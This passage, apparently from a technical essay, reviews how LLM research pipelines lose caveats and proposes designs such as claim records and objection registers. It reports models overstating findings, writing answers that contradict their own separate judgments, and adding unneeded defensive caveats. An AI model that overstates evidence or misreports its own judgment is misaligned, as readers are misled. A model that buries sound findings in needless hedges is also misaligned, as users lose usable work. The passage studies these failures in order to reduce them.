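|---|---|---|
| Study | Of 400 households surveyed in Lisbon and Porto, 60% would consider buying a filter if it cost less than €100. | – |
| Research notes | 60% of households would consider buying a filter if it cost less than €100. | The population |
| Draft | 60% of Portuguese households would consider buying a filter. | The condition |
| Executive summary | Most Portuguese households will buy a filter. | The hedge |

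Each change is small, so an agent that compares each version only with the one before it might not object to any of them. Together they turn two cities' interest in a cheap filter into a sales forecast for the whole country. Comparing the summary directly with the study would show all three.

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) offers a test for labeling such losses, which checks whether a claim is stronger than its source in any of five ways: the relation it asserts (such as a cause where the source showed only an association), its certainty, its scope, the time it applies to and the precision of its numbers. The executive summary fails on scope and certainty. Replacing "60%" with "most" passes because it makes the claim less precise.

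Even a fairly careful writer will often lose a caveat over several rewrites. If each rewrite keeps each caveat with probability $q$, independently of the others, then a sentence with $m$ caveats keeps them all through $k$ rewrites with probability $q^{mk}$. With $q = 0.9$, a sentence with three caveats has about a 39% chance of keeping them all through three rewrites.

*DeepFact* gives an example from a real study of 245 Duolingo learners. The accurate sentence listed grit among the factors associated with better listening scores and noted that motivation and age also played roles. The misleading version left out motivation and age, which made grit look like the main or only cause.

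### 4,900 summaries of scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had ten models summarise 200 abstracts, and some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles. They collected 4,900 summaries and looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

- A general statement without a number, such as "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call this a generic.
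- A result in the present tense, where the source might have used the past tense for what happened in one sample.
- A recommendation, where the source might only have described a result.

One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, taken once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

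The main measure is a net figure. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion, and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries did, so its rate of overgeneralisation was 45%. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Overgeneralisation, ordinary request | Overgeneralisation, accuracy requested |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 73% |
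| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 67% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 4% |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the three worst models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although it helped Claude. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt may have made them more likely, but they didn't test this.

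The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of full articles as in the summaries experts write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Because this figure compares odds, the share of summaries with a broad conclusion differed by a smaller factor. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, the models' share would be 76%, which is less than twice as high.

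### What the coding counts as an error

The psychologist Matt Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measures changes in wording but not whether the broader claim was reasonable. Abstracts in leading medical journals are unusually cautious, and a paper's discussion section may make broader claims than its abstract. *Journal Watch* is also a demanding comparison because specialists write it for clinicians. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that other science writers might overgeneralise more.

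The study's examples support part of this criticism. One abstract said bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer, and DeepSeek's change to "is associated" counts as an overgeneralisation. So does a much worse change by ChatGPT-4o, which turned an association between healthy habits and a lower risk of diabetes into a statement that each habit lowers the risk.

Tense affects the headline numbers more than the list of three changes suggests, because a generic is by definition in the present tense. In the breakdown for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed the past tense to the present, for every prompt. The results are strong evidence that models drop the past tense, but weaker evidence of how often a summary would mislead a doctor.

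Grawitch also tried the three prompts on the paper itself with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. A test on one paper can't show that newer models no longer have the problem, but it is a reason to look for larger tests.

### Tests on newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty instead of tense. Models rewrote scientific findings as news and paraphrased sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged, without knowing which text was the original, which of the two sounded more certain. These are the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies:

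| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three models still changed the certainty of many sentences, usually raising it. However, GPT-5.4 made scientific findings less certain twice as often as it made them more certain. Human news writers changed the certainty of the findings in only 24% of cases, though they had other aims and information. People agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. However, the judge model matched the average human view better than a typical annotator did.

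A pipeline with several hand-offs can rewrite the same finding several times. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five. If each rewrite had independently raised the certainty of a fifth of the remaining sentences, the share would have reached 67%. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite. The independence formula above therefore probably overstates how much certainty later rewrites add, and the first agent to paraphrase a source deserves the closest check.

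The proposed remedies are unreliable. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's word choice least random, but Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased changes in certainty. Telling models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42%. The remaining increases and decreases roughly balanced, so the average change was near zero even though two in five sentences still overstated or understated the original certainty.

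Models writing whole research reports in late 2026 also overstated their conclusions, some much more often than others. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 materially overstated 45 to 54% of its conclusions, depending on the set of questions, about twice the share for GPT Sol 5.6. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summarising science because its older versions stayed closest to the source. The newer results measure something different, but they make that advice hard to rely on.

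### Right in judgment, wrong in writing

A leader might overstate a finding because it misjudged the evidence, or it might judge the evidence correctly but still overstate it in writing. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) separated these two causes using 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers that had appeared after the models' training. A model searched only earlier papers and answered a researcher who asked whether anyone had already studied the question. In a fresh session with the same search results, the model also gave a yes-or-no answer and a probability.

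| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |

The ordinary answers rarely said outright that someone had studied the question. They mostly called it open but described earlier papers as covering nearly all of it. For example, GPT-6 Sol wrote "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", but its separate judgment was no.

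The answers also left out the limits of what the earlier papers had tested. Across the six models, the answers made 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of them were wrong. When the models checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 claims.

The yes-or-no format probably exaggerates the gap a little. GPT-6 Sol gave a 30% chance that someone had studied the question in that example, so some hedging was fair. But in a larger set of open questions, models put the probability at 10% or less in 210 cases, and in 127 of those their ordinary answers still suggested that earlier work had answered at least part of the question. When the models had an earlier paper that answered the question, they said so plainly 88 to 100% of the time, so they weren't simply calling everything new.

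Zyskind then built the answers from a template that began with the model's separate judgment, followed by what the closest paper left unanswered, according to the model's own check. For GPT-6 Astra, the share of answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8% to 95%. Just telling models to begin with their judgment helped much less. In a test where all six models received the same papers, it raised the average from 52% to 63%, because later sentences made the question sound partly answered again.

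This suggests that making the leader better at judging evidence may not be enough to keep caveats in the final report. A leader may correctly answer no when asked only whether a survey of two cities supports a claim about Portugal, yet still write the national claim when it has to produce a smooth paragraph. A designer could first ask the leader for a verdict on each important claim, then compare the finished sentence with that verdict. Structured claim records, which a later section covers, are one way to store the verdicts.

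But the experiment didn't test a leader. It asked one question at a time, mostly about machine learning, and AI models labelled the answers. A template can handle a single verdict more easily than the connected argument of a long report. It also preserves the model's mistakes. With shared papers, Claude Opus 5.5 judged only 85% of the questions open, so it described them as open in only 85% of its rebuilt answers. Waiting for better models may not help. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between what they judged and what they wrote.

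### Why the wording becomes firmer

Caveats don't seem to disappear only because an executive summary lacks room for them. Belem and colleagues found that differences in length didn't fully explain the increase in certainty, and that models changed the certainty of 38 to 64% of scientific findings even when asked only to paraphrase one sentence. Singha Roy and colleagues didn't find more overstatement when the same system cited more documents. An open research agent called QUEST read only about ten documents per report and still overstated 55 to 73% of its conclusions. Longer reports from the same system tended to overstate slightly more, whereas a shortage of space would cause more overstatement in shorter ones.

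Training may reward firm wording. Developers often train models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the reward models it tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, and that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. Older judge models also marked down correct answers for expressing doubt. Belem and colleagues caution that nobody has shown this kind of training causes the changes in rewriting. They tested another explanation, that models strengthen the claims they already believe, and found no meaningful relationship.

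Readers may not want such firm prose. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people how to report a statistically significant result with a medium effect. Of the four wordings, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 picked the unqualified version 52% of the time, often because it would be clear to non-experts. If human preferences taught models to sound confident, those preferences came from a different situation, perhaps one in which raters quickly compared whole answers.

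The same study suggests that models may also read general statements too broadly. In it, 432 people, including psychologists and biomedical researchers, read 18 research conclusions, as did ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They rated how widely generic conclusions applied on a five-point scale. Compared with laypeople, psychologists gave ratings 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher.

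The past tense also lowered the two models' ratings of how broadly a result applies less than it lowered laypeople's. A model that rates "was effective" and "is effective" as about equally broad may be less likely to preserve the difference when it writes, although a rating task can't prove this. Across all the groups, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points, which answers part of Grawitch's objection because it shows that tense does affect how broadly people think a result applies, though only moderately.

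Some of the overstatement comes from the sources. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had one model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate how strongly papers in eight journals from one publisher stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, so an agent that reads only the abstract will usually get a stronger version. The sections differed little in the other two journals, which covered the humanities and social sciences. Abstracts may also be losing their hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts and found 22.8% fewer of them after language models came into use.

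Abstracts that overstate their papers' findings can't explain the results of Peters and Chin-Yee, though, because their main test compared each summary with the abstract the model had read. A pipeline can lose caveats both by relying on such an abstract and by rewriting its source too firmly. Reading the full paper helps only with the first problem.

### Hand-offs that omit the uncertainty

In a pipeline, a caveat can also disappear because no agent sends it. Suppose a drafting agent is unsure whether a rival's market share is 30% or 22% and writes 30%. The leader receives the same "30%" as it would from an agent that was sure. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this confidence laundering, where an uncertain decision arrives as a clean number or a completed field and the next agent trusts it too much. The next agent can estimate the risk again,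 but it can't recover which alternatives the first agent considered or how close the choice was.

In these experiments, giving the next agent some signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model tested. The researchers also asked a small Qwen model the same questions several times and measured its uncertainty by the spread of its answers. Signals from the model's internal activations predicted that spread better than a confidence score or a written statement of doubt did. This is early evidence from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A firm that rents its models usually can't read their activations, so for most report pipelines the practical choice is between a confidence score and a written statement of doubt.

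*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) suggests writing a caveat as a sentence rather than a number. It measured how far one agent's message shifted the views of later agents. The full message had an effect of 0.097 on the paper's scale. The effect fell to 0.021 when the message contained only numbers for the agent's position and confidence, and to 0.067 when it contained only the written reasons. The test tracked how an opinion spreads, not a caveat, but a leader may similarly pay little attention to "confidence: 0.6" beside a claim. "The two sources disagree, and the newer one gives 30%" is harder to overlook and gives the leader something specific to check.

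### When caveats bury the main point

A pipeline with a skeptic may also add unnecessary caveats. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol to expand 25 short business drafts into reports of about 500 words. One draft set a target of cutting the average processing time from 14 days to five. The resulting report included a caveat that delivering the technology alone would not show that the project had met its objectives, though the draft had never suggested it would.

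A judge model counted 59 defensive statements across the 25 reports, and only 80% of the drafts' claims survived. Telling the writer to avoid defensive writing reduced the statements to 7, but the reports then contained 51 unsupported facts. When a separate agent filtered the reviewer's objections before the writer saw them, the reports contained 2 defensive statements and no unsupported facts, and 93% of the drafts' claims survived.

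A vague objection from a skeptic can apparently also affect claims it does not concern. When the writer received broad review points, it kept only 40% of the claims unrelated to them. Splitting the points into single issues raised this to 70%, and an instruction not to weaken unrelated claims raised it to 88%.

Chang's study used one judge model and a small set of drafts, and some of the caveats it counted as unnecessary might be useful. For example, a supervisor could well want to know that installing software doesn't guarantee faster processing. The results support the claim that objections spread into unrelated passages more strongly than the claim that a writer should see fewer objections.

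A hedge can also be inaccurate. Qualifications in GPT-6 Astra's ordinary answers often obscured its correct judgment, and a researcher who read those answers might have given up a good project. In Peters and colleagues' survey of wordings, people objected to unhedged generic statements and also to "might". One wrote that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

Specific limits are more useful than general signs of caution. "Some households might potentially be interested in a filter, although further research is needed" sounds careful but gives the firm nothing to act on. "In Lisbon and Porto, 60% of households would consider a filter under €100" is shorter and includes the cities surveyed and the price limit.

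## Designs that keep objections and caveats in the report

A writing agent can't keep a caveat it hasn't read, and research agents often cite pages they haven't opened. Singha Roy and colleagues found that on one benchmark, GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets, with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet that short could easily include the 60% figure from the household survey but leave out the two cities.

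### Full sources and instructions about certainty

The same researchers had both models write their reports on 61 questions again. In some versions, the model received the full text of the documents its first report had cited. In some, the prompt told it to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially overstated:

| Version | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
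|---|---|---|
| Original report with web search | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone reduced Luna's overstatement much, but together they removed more than half of the overstatement in both models' reports. The new reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained slightly fewer conclusions, so the models didn't reduce overstatement simply by writing less.

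This remedy needs no extra agent. The exact percentages are uncertain because a person using the same scale agreed with only 62% of the judge model's verdicts that a claim was materially overstated. The test also didn't measure coverage, so the more careful reports may have omitted something important.

Full documents are about 117,000 tokens long for Luna's reports and 324,000 for Sonnet's. Singha Roy and colleagues also tried a shorter hand-off of only the quotations that their supporting agent and skeptic had already collected to rate each conclusion. The original models then revised their drafts without searching again, and GPT-5 scored the results against expert rubrics.

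| What the model received for revision | Luna: tokens | Luna: score change | Sonnet 5: tokens | Sonnet 5: score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | +0.4 | – | +1.1 |
| Full cited documents | 117,000 | +4.1 | 324,000 | +9.7 |
| Collected quotations | 11,000 | +4.4 | 65,000 | +12.0 |

The quotations worked at least as well as the full documents. They reduce the number of tokens the writer uses but not the pipeline's total, because two other agents first have to read everything. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the drafts, so they had more content that could earn points on a rubric. But revising without new material made the reports about 1.5 times as long and barely changed their scores, so length is probably not the main reason for the higher scores.

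In this test, the writer received a skeptic's evidence directly, and the report improved. But the writer also received supporting quotations, and no version of the test left out the skeptic's evidence, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the skeptic.

### Writing from claims linked to sources

A writer agent given better material can still attach the wrong source to a claim or invent one. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in finished reports back through three open research systems. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as relying on another agent's text without citing it. A better search agent would have prevented few of the orchestrator's errors.

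A writer that composes its text from claims with sources already attached should have fewer chances to make either kind of mistake. The method is easiest to follow with the survey of 400 households. Before anyone writes prose, an agent stores a record of the result:

- **Claim:** 60% of households would consider buying a filter.
- **Source passage:** the survey's own sentence, copied word for word.
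- **Population:** households in Lisbon and Porto.
- **Condition:** a price below €100.
- **Strongest permitted wording:** "would consider".

The leader selects the records the report needs and writes a paragraph from them, linking each sentence to its record. An auditor then compares each sentence with its record. "Most Portuguese households will buy a filter" fails this check because its population, condition and wording differ from the survey's, and the auditor can see this even if the sentence has been rewritten many times. If a record later changes, the links show which sentences need editing.

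*Provenance Before Prose* (2026) goes further for statistical reports. It fixes each claim's source, numbers, direction and permitted strength in a ledger, and ordinary software prints all the numerical content from that ledger. The language model writes only short connecting paragraphs, and the system stops if the model leaves out a required section, instead of issuing a partial report. This design is a stricter version of the template that helped GPT-6 Astra state its own judgment plainly. It suits a table of test results better than an argument about whether to enter a market, where much of the meaning is in the connecting paragraphs.

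*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AutoPaper, which keeps a similar record for every candidate sentence in a scientific paper. The record includes the citation's status, whether the evidence supports the sentence, the level of hedging and the next permitted revision. One check uses the state of the evidence to set the range of allowed wording, so a sentence can fail for being too firm even when its citation is correct.

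All these designs depend on the first record. If the agent that creates it leaves out "Lisbon and Porto", the auditor will approve the national claim because it matches the record. The word-for-word source passage guards against this, but only if the auditor reads it. Some checks use a summary instead. In Mr Dre, the report-revision benchmark, Chen and colleagues had the small model GPT-4.1-nano summarise each cited page, and the judge model then compared the summary with the claim. This is reasonable for a benchmark with thousands of citations, but a summary can omit the limit the judge should look for.

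### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a bad claim

When an audit finds an unsupported claim, the pipeline can delete it, replace it with a sentence from the source, or rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared these three options on 7,926 claims in texts that models generated from retrieved documents. A verifier marked 3,014 of the claims for repair.

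| Method | Claims kept | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every marked claim | 4,912 | 62.0% |
| Replace with source text where possible, otherwise delete | 5,678 | 71.6% |
| Rewrite if the result passes a check, otherwise replace or delete | 6,284 | 79.3% |

The third method kept the most marked claims, although rewriting often failed. The final check rejected 773 of the 1,686 new versions the rewriter proposed. Even with replacement as a second option, 54% of the marked claims disappeared.

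These numbers show how much a strict deletion rule removes, but not whether the claims that remain are true. Suppose the verifier marks the claim "60% of Portuguese households would consider buying a filter". Deleting it removes the survey from the report altogether. The firm would still have something it can use if the claim were replaced with the survey's own sentence, including its limits, or rewritten, which can change "Portuguese households" to "households in Lisbon and Porto".

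Whichever method the pipeline uses, it should probably leave the rest of the report alone. In Mr Dre, full rewrites lost many correct points, while a separate reviser that made narrower edits lost fewer but damaged citations more. The prompts in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) instruct the agent to treat the report as finished once it passes review and not to "polish" the text by rewriting it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an auditor that lists issues in order of priority, after which the system repairs only the verified ones. This loop repeats until the report reaches a set quality score or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds, but such a score can rise without the text improving.

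Local editing can leave a report inconsistent. If the firm corrects the certification time from three months to nine, the launch schedule, the budget and perhaps the recommendation have to change too, but an editor that sees only the paragraph about certification will leave the old launch date in place. Links between sentences and claim records are most useful here, because they let a program find the sentences a correction affects and edit only those.

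### Merging opinions by a formal rule

Claim records don't help the leader decide what to write when its sources conflict. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) use belief merging to make that decision instead of leaving it to the language model that writes the prose. Belief merging is a method from logic for combining sets of beliefs that contradict one another.

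The test material was film reviews. A model first reads each review and records whether the critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot, pacing and performances. A program then considers every possible overall description $\omega$ of the film and measures its distance $d(\omega, K_i)$ from each review $K_i$, which in the simplest case is the number of aspects on which they differ. It combines the distances with a function $f$ and picks the description with the lowest total:

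$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} f\big(d(\omega,K_1),\dots,d(\omega,K_n)\big).$$

If several descriptions tie, the program averages them. A language model then turns each result into a sentence and the sentences into a paragraph.

Suppose two critics like a film's plot and pacing and a third dislikes both. There are four possible descriptions:

| Description | Distance from each critic | Sum | Largest distance |
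|---|---|---|---|
| Good plot, good pacing | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good plot, poor pacing | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Poor plot, good pacing | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Poor plot, poor pacing | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 2 |

If $f$ adds the distances, the first description is chosen and the third critic's view is left out. With simple yes-or-no opinions, this is the same as a majority vote on each aspect. If $f$ takes the largest distance instead, the two middle descriptions tie. Their average is halfway between good and poor on both aspects, so the summary will describe opinion as mixed. This reflects the dissent, but the summary would be the same if 99 critics had liked the film and one had not. Aghaebe and colleagues present belief merging as an alternative to majority voting, but this is true only for some choices of $f$.

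GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several qualities. These are the scores for showing where the critics disagreed:

| Model writing the summary | All reviews fused by the model | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Belief merging made the two LLaMA models perform much better, hardly affected the Qwen models and made GPT-5 worse. The merging rule may not account for all of the LLaMA models' improvement. In the belief-merging condition, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had already read the reviews and extracted the opinions, while in the other condition the small LLaMA models had to read everything themselves. When the researchers read summaries of 50 films for which the methods' scores differed clearly, they found that GPT-5 working directly from the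 reviews was the most systematic at distinguishing majority and minority views. These results give a firm with a strong leader model little reason to adopt belief merging.

All the experiments together took only about 13 days on one A100 processor and $600 in GPT fees. Adapting the method to reports would be harder, because film critics give opinions on a short, fixed list of aspects, while research drafts contain open-ended facts. Averaging market shares of 30% and 22% gives 26%, which no source reports. Two drafts that don't mention the resin ban shouldn't be counted as votes against it. Aghaebe and colleagues list a version of this problem as a limitation, since some critics don't mention every aspect, so their records are incomplete.

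### Keeping both reports

Microsoft's Model Council avoids most of these decisions by not merging the reports. According to the company's help page, the Researcher agent sends the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model at the same time, and the user receives both reports in full. gauravanand adds that a third model, the judge, writes a cover letter that summarises the main findings, shows where the reports agree or differ in magnitude, framing or interpretation, and lists what each contributes that the other doesn't.

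The two agents don't read each other's drafts, so they can't become alike in the way that Ann and colleagues measured. The cover letter also has a heading for points that only one model found, where the resin ban would belong in the water-filter case. The judge may still overlook the ban, because a cover letter is a synthesis like any other, but a reader can find it in the full report, which an ordinary merger would not preserve.

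This design requires two complete research runs and a judging step, and it leaves the reader to decide whether the rival's share is 30% or 22%. It gives less protection to someone who reads only the cover letter. It also has no skeptic, so if both reports wrongly claim that certification takes three months, the judge will list that claim as a point of agreement.

Microsoft's announcement gives benchmark scores for Critique but not for Council. A fair test of Council would need a measure other than a single report's rubric score, perhaps whether people make better decisions with the two reports and the letter than with one merged report. Council is available only through Microsoft's Frontier programme for experimental features, and the company warns that these features may change.

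### An objection register

A firm that needs one report can keep the objections separate instead of the drafts. An objection register is a table in which each objection has its own row from the moment the skeptic raises it until the final text. Suppose a more thorough skeptic reviews the water-filter draft and raises four points:

| No. | Objection | Evidence | Decision | Place in the final text |
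|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 9% growth covers three years, not one | Sentence in the market study | Accepted | Market section, with the corrected period |
| 2 | The largest rival has 22% of sales, not 30% | Trade article | Rejected, because the draft's source is newer | Note on disputed figures |
| 3 | The survey covered only Lisbon and Porto | Survey's description of its sample | Accepted | Demand section and executive summary |
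| 4 | A proposed regulation would ban the resin | Text of the proposal | Unresolved, because no source gives the date of the vote | Risk section and recommendation |

The skeptic fills in the first three columns. The author or leader then enters a decision, must give a reason for rejecting an objection or leaving it open, and marks the passage where the result appears. Before the report goes out, a program checks for rows without a decision and for accepted or unresolved objections without a marked passage. This check would have flagged the missing resin ban.

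It is important that the leader can mark an objection "unresolved", because otherwise it has to accept or reject objections that the evidence doesn't settle. For the resin ban, the final text could say, "A proposed regulation would ban the resin in our filters. We found no date for the vote, and if we enter before then, we may have to redesign the product." The firm might also add a rule, like DSA's risk check, that stops the leader from recommending unconditional entry while a serious objection is unresolved.

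The program can confirm that a marked passage exists, but not that it adequately addresses the objection. A leader could attach objection 4 to the line "monitor regulatory developments" and pass the check, so another model or a person has to compare each passage with its objection. The register also doesn't include the certification error, because even the more thorough skeptic in this example missed it.

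Some evidence supports several parts of the design. Singha Roy and colleagues gave the writer quotations, each with a note on how it affected the claim and a rating of its strength, and these annotated quotations improved the reports. Their format is close to the register's evidence column. In Chang's experiment with business drafts, splitting broad review points into single issues protected more of the unrelated claims, which supports giving each objection its own row. Ma and colleagues' results are a reason to put the source itself in the evidence column rather than the skeptic's opinion of it.

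*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) most directly tests the decision to keep a claim or send it back. Its ledger stores each claim with the evidence, a predicted relation between them, a confidence level, a short rationale and a flag for the author's attention. Supported claims stay in the draft, while unsupported, contradicted or mixed ones are revised, researched further or removed. The test used 2,335 examples from collections of real-world fact-checks, climate claims and scientific claims. It measured how well a model judges single claims against supplied evidence, so a good result wouldn't establish that the finished reports are more accurate.

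An earlier result is a reason for modest expectations. When Brown and colleagues required a judge to cite evidence for every criterion, the judge made only slightly fewer harmful reversals but considerably fewer helpful ones. Requiring a leader to fill in an evidence column may therefore make it more reluctant to change anything, whether or not the objection is right.

Other parts are only reasonable design choices, including the "unresolved" option, the required reason for a rejection, and the final check that each objection appears in the text. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* describes a related tool that the agent must call to record conflicting evidence as soon as it finds any, but the use of this tool in a system isn't evidence that it improves the reports.

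A register takes up little of the leader's context, and most of the work is in checking its rows. On a good draft, a skeptic may raise 12 objections of which only two are right. If a person needs three minutes per row to open the source and decide, correcting those two claims takes 36 minutes. That may be worth the time before the firm enters a new country, but not for a weekly news summary. The register also helps the firm judge the skeptic, because a long run of well-founded rejections suggests that it objects too often.

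*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main burden of using an AI-written report is tracing its claims to their sources. It suggests four measures: how many claims have a traceable source, whether those sources support them, how openly the report shows contradictions, and how much work an audit takes. A register should improve the last two, and a firm could test the effect on audit work by timing its auditors with and without one.

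### Testing a pipeline with planted errors and caveats

A firm can build its own benchmark by inserting known errors and caveats into its drafts and counting how many of each remain after review. Suppose the water-filter firm takes ten old drafts and has someone verify 20 correct claims in each. It then adds four errors and four caveats to each draft, which gives 40 errors, 40 caveats and 200 claims known to be right.

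The errors should resemble those the firm worries about, such as a three-year figure presented as annual, and the sources should contain the evidence needed to correct them. A source should also support each caveat, so that no agent has a good reason to remove it. If the pipeline merges two drafts, some true findings should appear in only one draft.

The firm then runs the same drafts through two versions of the pipeline. In one, the skeptic objects and the author revises. In the other, the author revises alone, with a budget equal to the full cost of the skeptic's version, including the cost of the text the agents read. The leader writes the final report in both. A third version could add the objection register.

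The firm can borrow its scoring procedure from *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026). A model first lists the claims in the original text. It then receives the original, the list and a rewrite, with no information about which model or prompt produced the rewrite, and labels each claim with a status such as kept, strengthened or weakened. If a planted caveat has disappeared, the model should label the claim it limited as "strengthened". Judge models are poor at detecting such changes, so a person should check a good share of the labels. The firm should also decide in advance whether a caveat survives if it appears in an appendix but not in the executive summary, since readers who stop at the summary won't see it.

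The firm should save every hand-off as well as the final report. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that two well-known methods for detecting hallucinations examine a single model's output, whereas in a pipeline one agent's unsupported claim becomes the next agent's input. *DRBench Pro* (2026) notes that analysing retrieval and writing together helps locate failures. If a caveat appears in the skeptic's objections but not in the revised draft, changing the leader's prompt won't help.

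Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Author revises alone | Skeptic objects, author revises |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors repaired | 10 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Right claims made wrong | 4 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| Planted caveats that survive | 34 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

With the skeptic, 28 of 40 caveats survive, or 70%. A sample of 40 leaves much room for chance. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ items, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

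$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

which here runs from about 55 to 82%. Even that is too narrow if caveats in the same report tend to survive or disappear together. With four caveats per report and a correlation of 0.2 between them, 40 caveats carry about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 50 to 84%.

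The author working alone kept six more caveats, but that difference could be due to chance. Both versions started from the same drafts, so the firm can compare them caveat by caveat. Suppose eight caveats survived only when the author worked alone and two survived only with the skeptic. If the skeptic made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time. With four times as many caveats and the same proportions, the split would be 32 to 8, and one at least that uneven would happen about once in 5,000 tests. The original forty caveats are enough to identify a disastrous pipeline but not to choose between two decent ones.

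The repair and harm rates behind the first two rows of the table carry over to real drafts better than the total number of errors removed. With the skeptic, the repair rate is 55% and the harm rate 4%. For the author alone, they are 25% and 2%. The skeptic's version ended with 14 fewer wrong claims than it started with, and the author's with 6 fewer, but the firm had put 40 errors among the 240 claims. A good draft would contain far fewer, so the skeptic's advantage in the totals may not hold there.

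Now apply those rates to a real draft of 200 claims with six errors. The author alone would repair 1.5 errors on average and create 3.9. With the skeptic, the pipeline would repair 3.3 and create 7.8. Both versions make the report worse, and the skeptic's version does more damage. In general, if the skeptic adds $\Delta r$ to the repair rate and $\Delta h$ to the harm rate, it beats revision by the author alone only on drafts whose accuracy is below

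$$\frac{\Delta r}{\Delta r + \Delta h} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.02} \approx 94\%.$$

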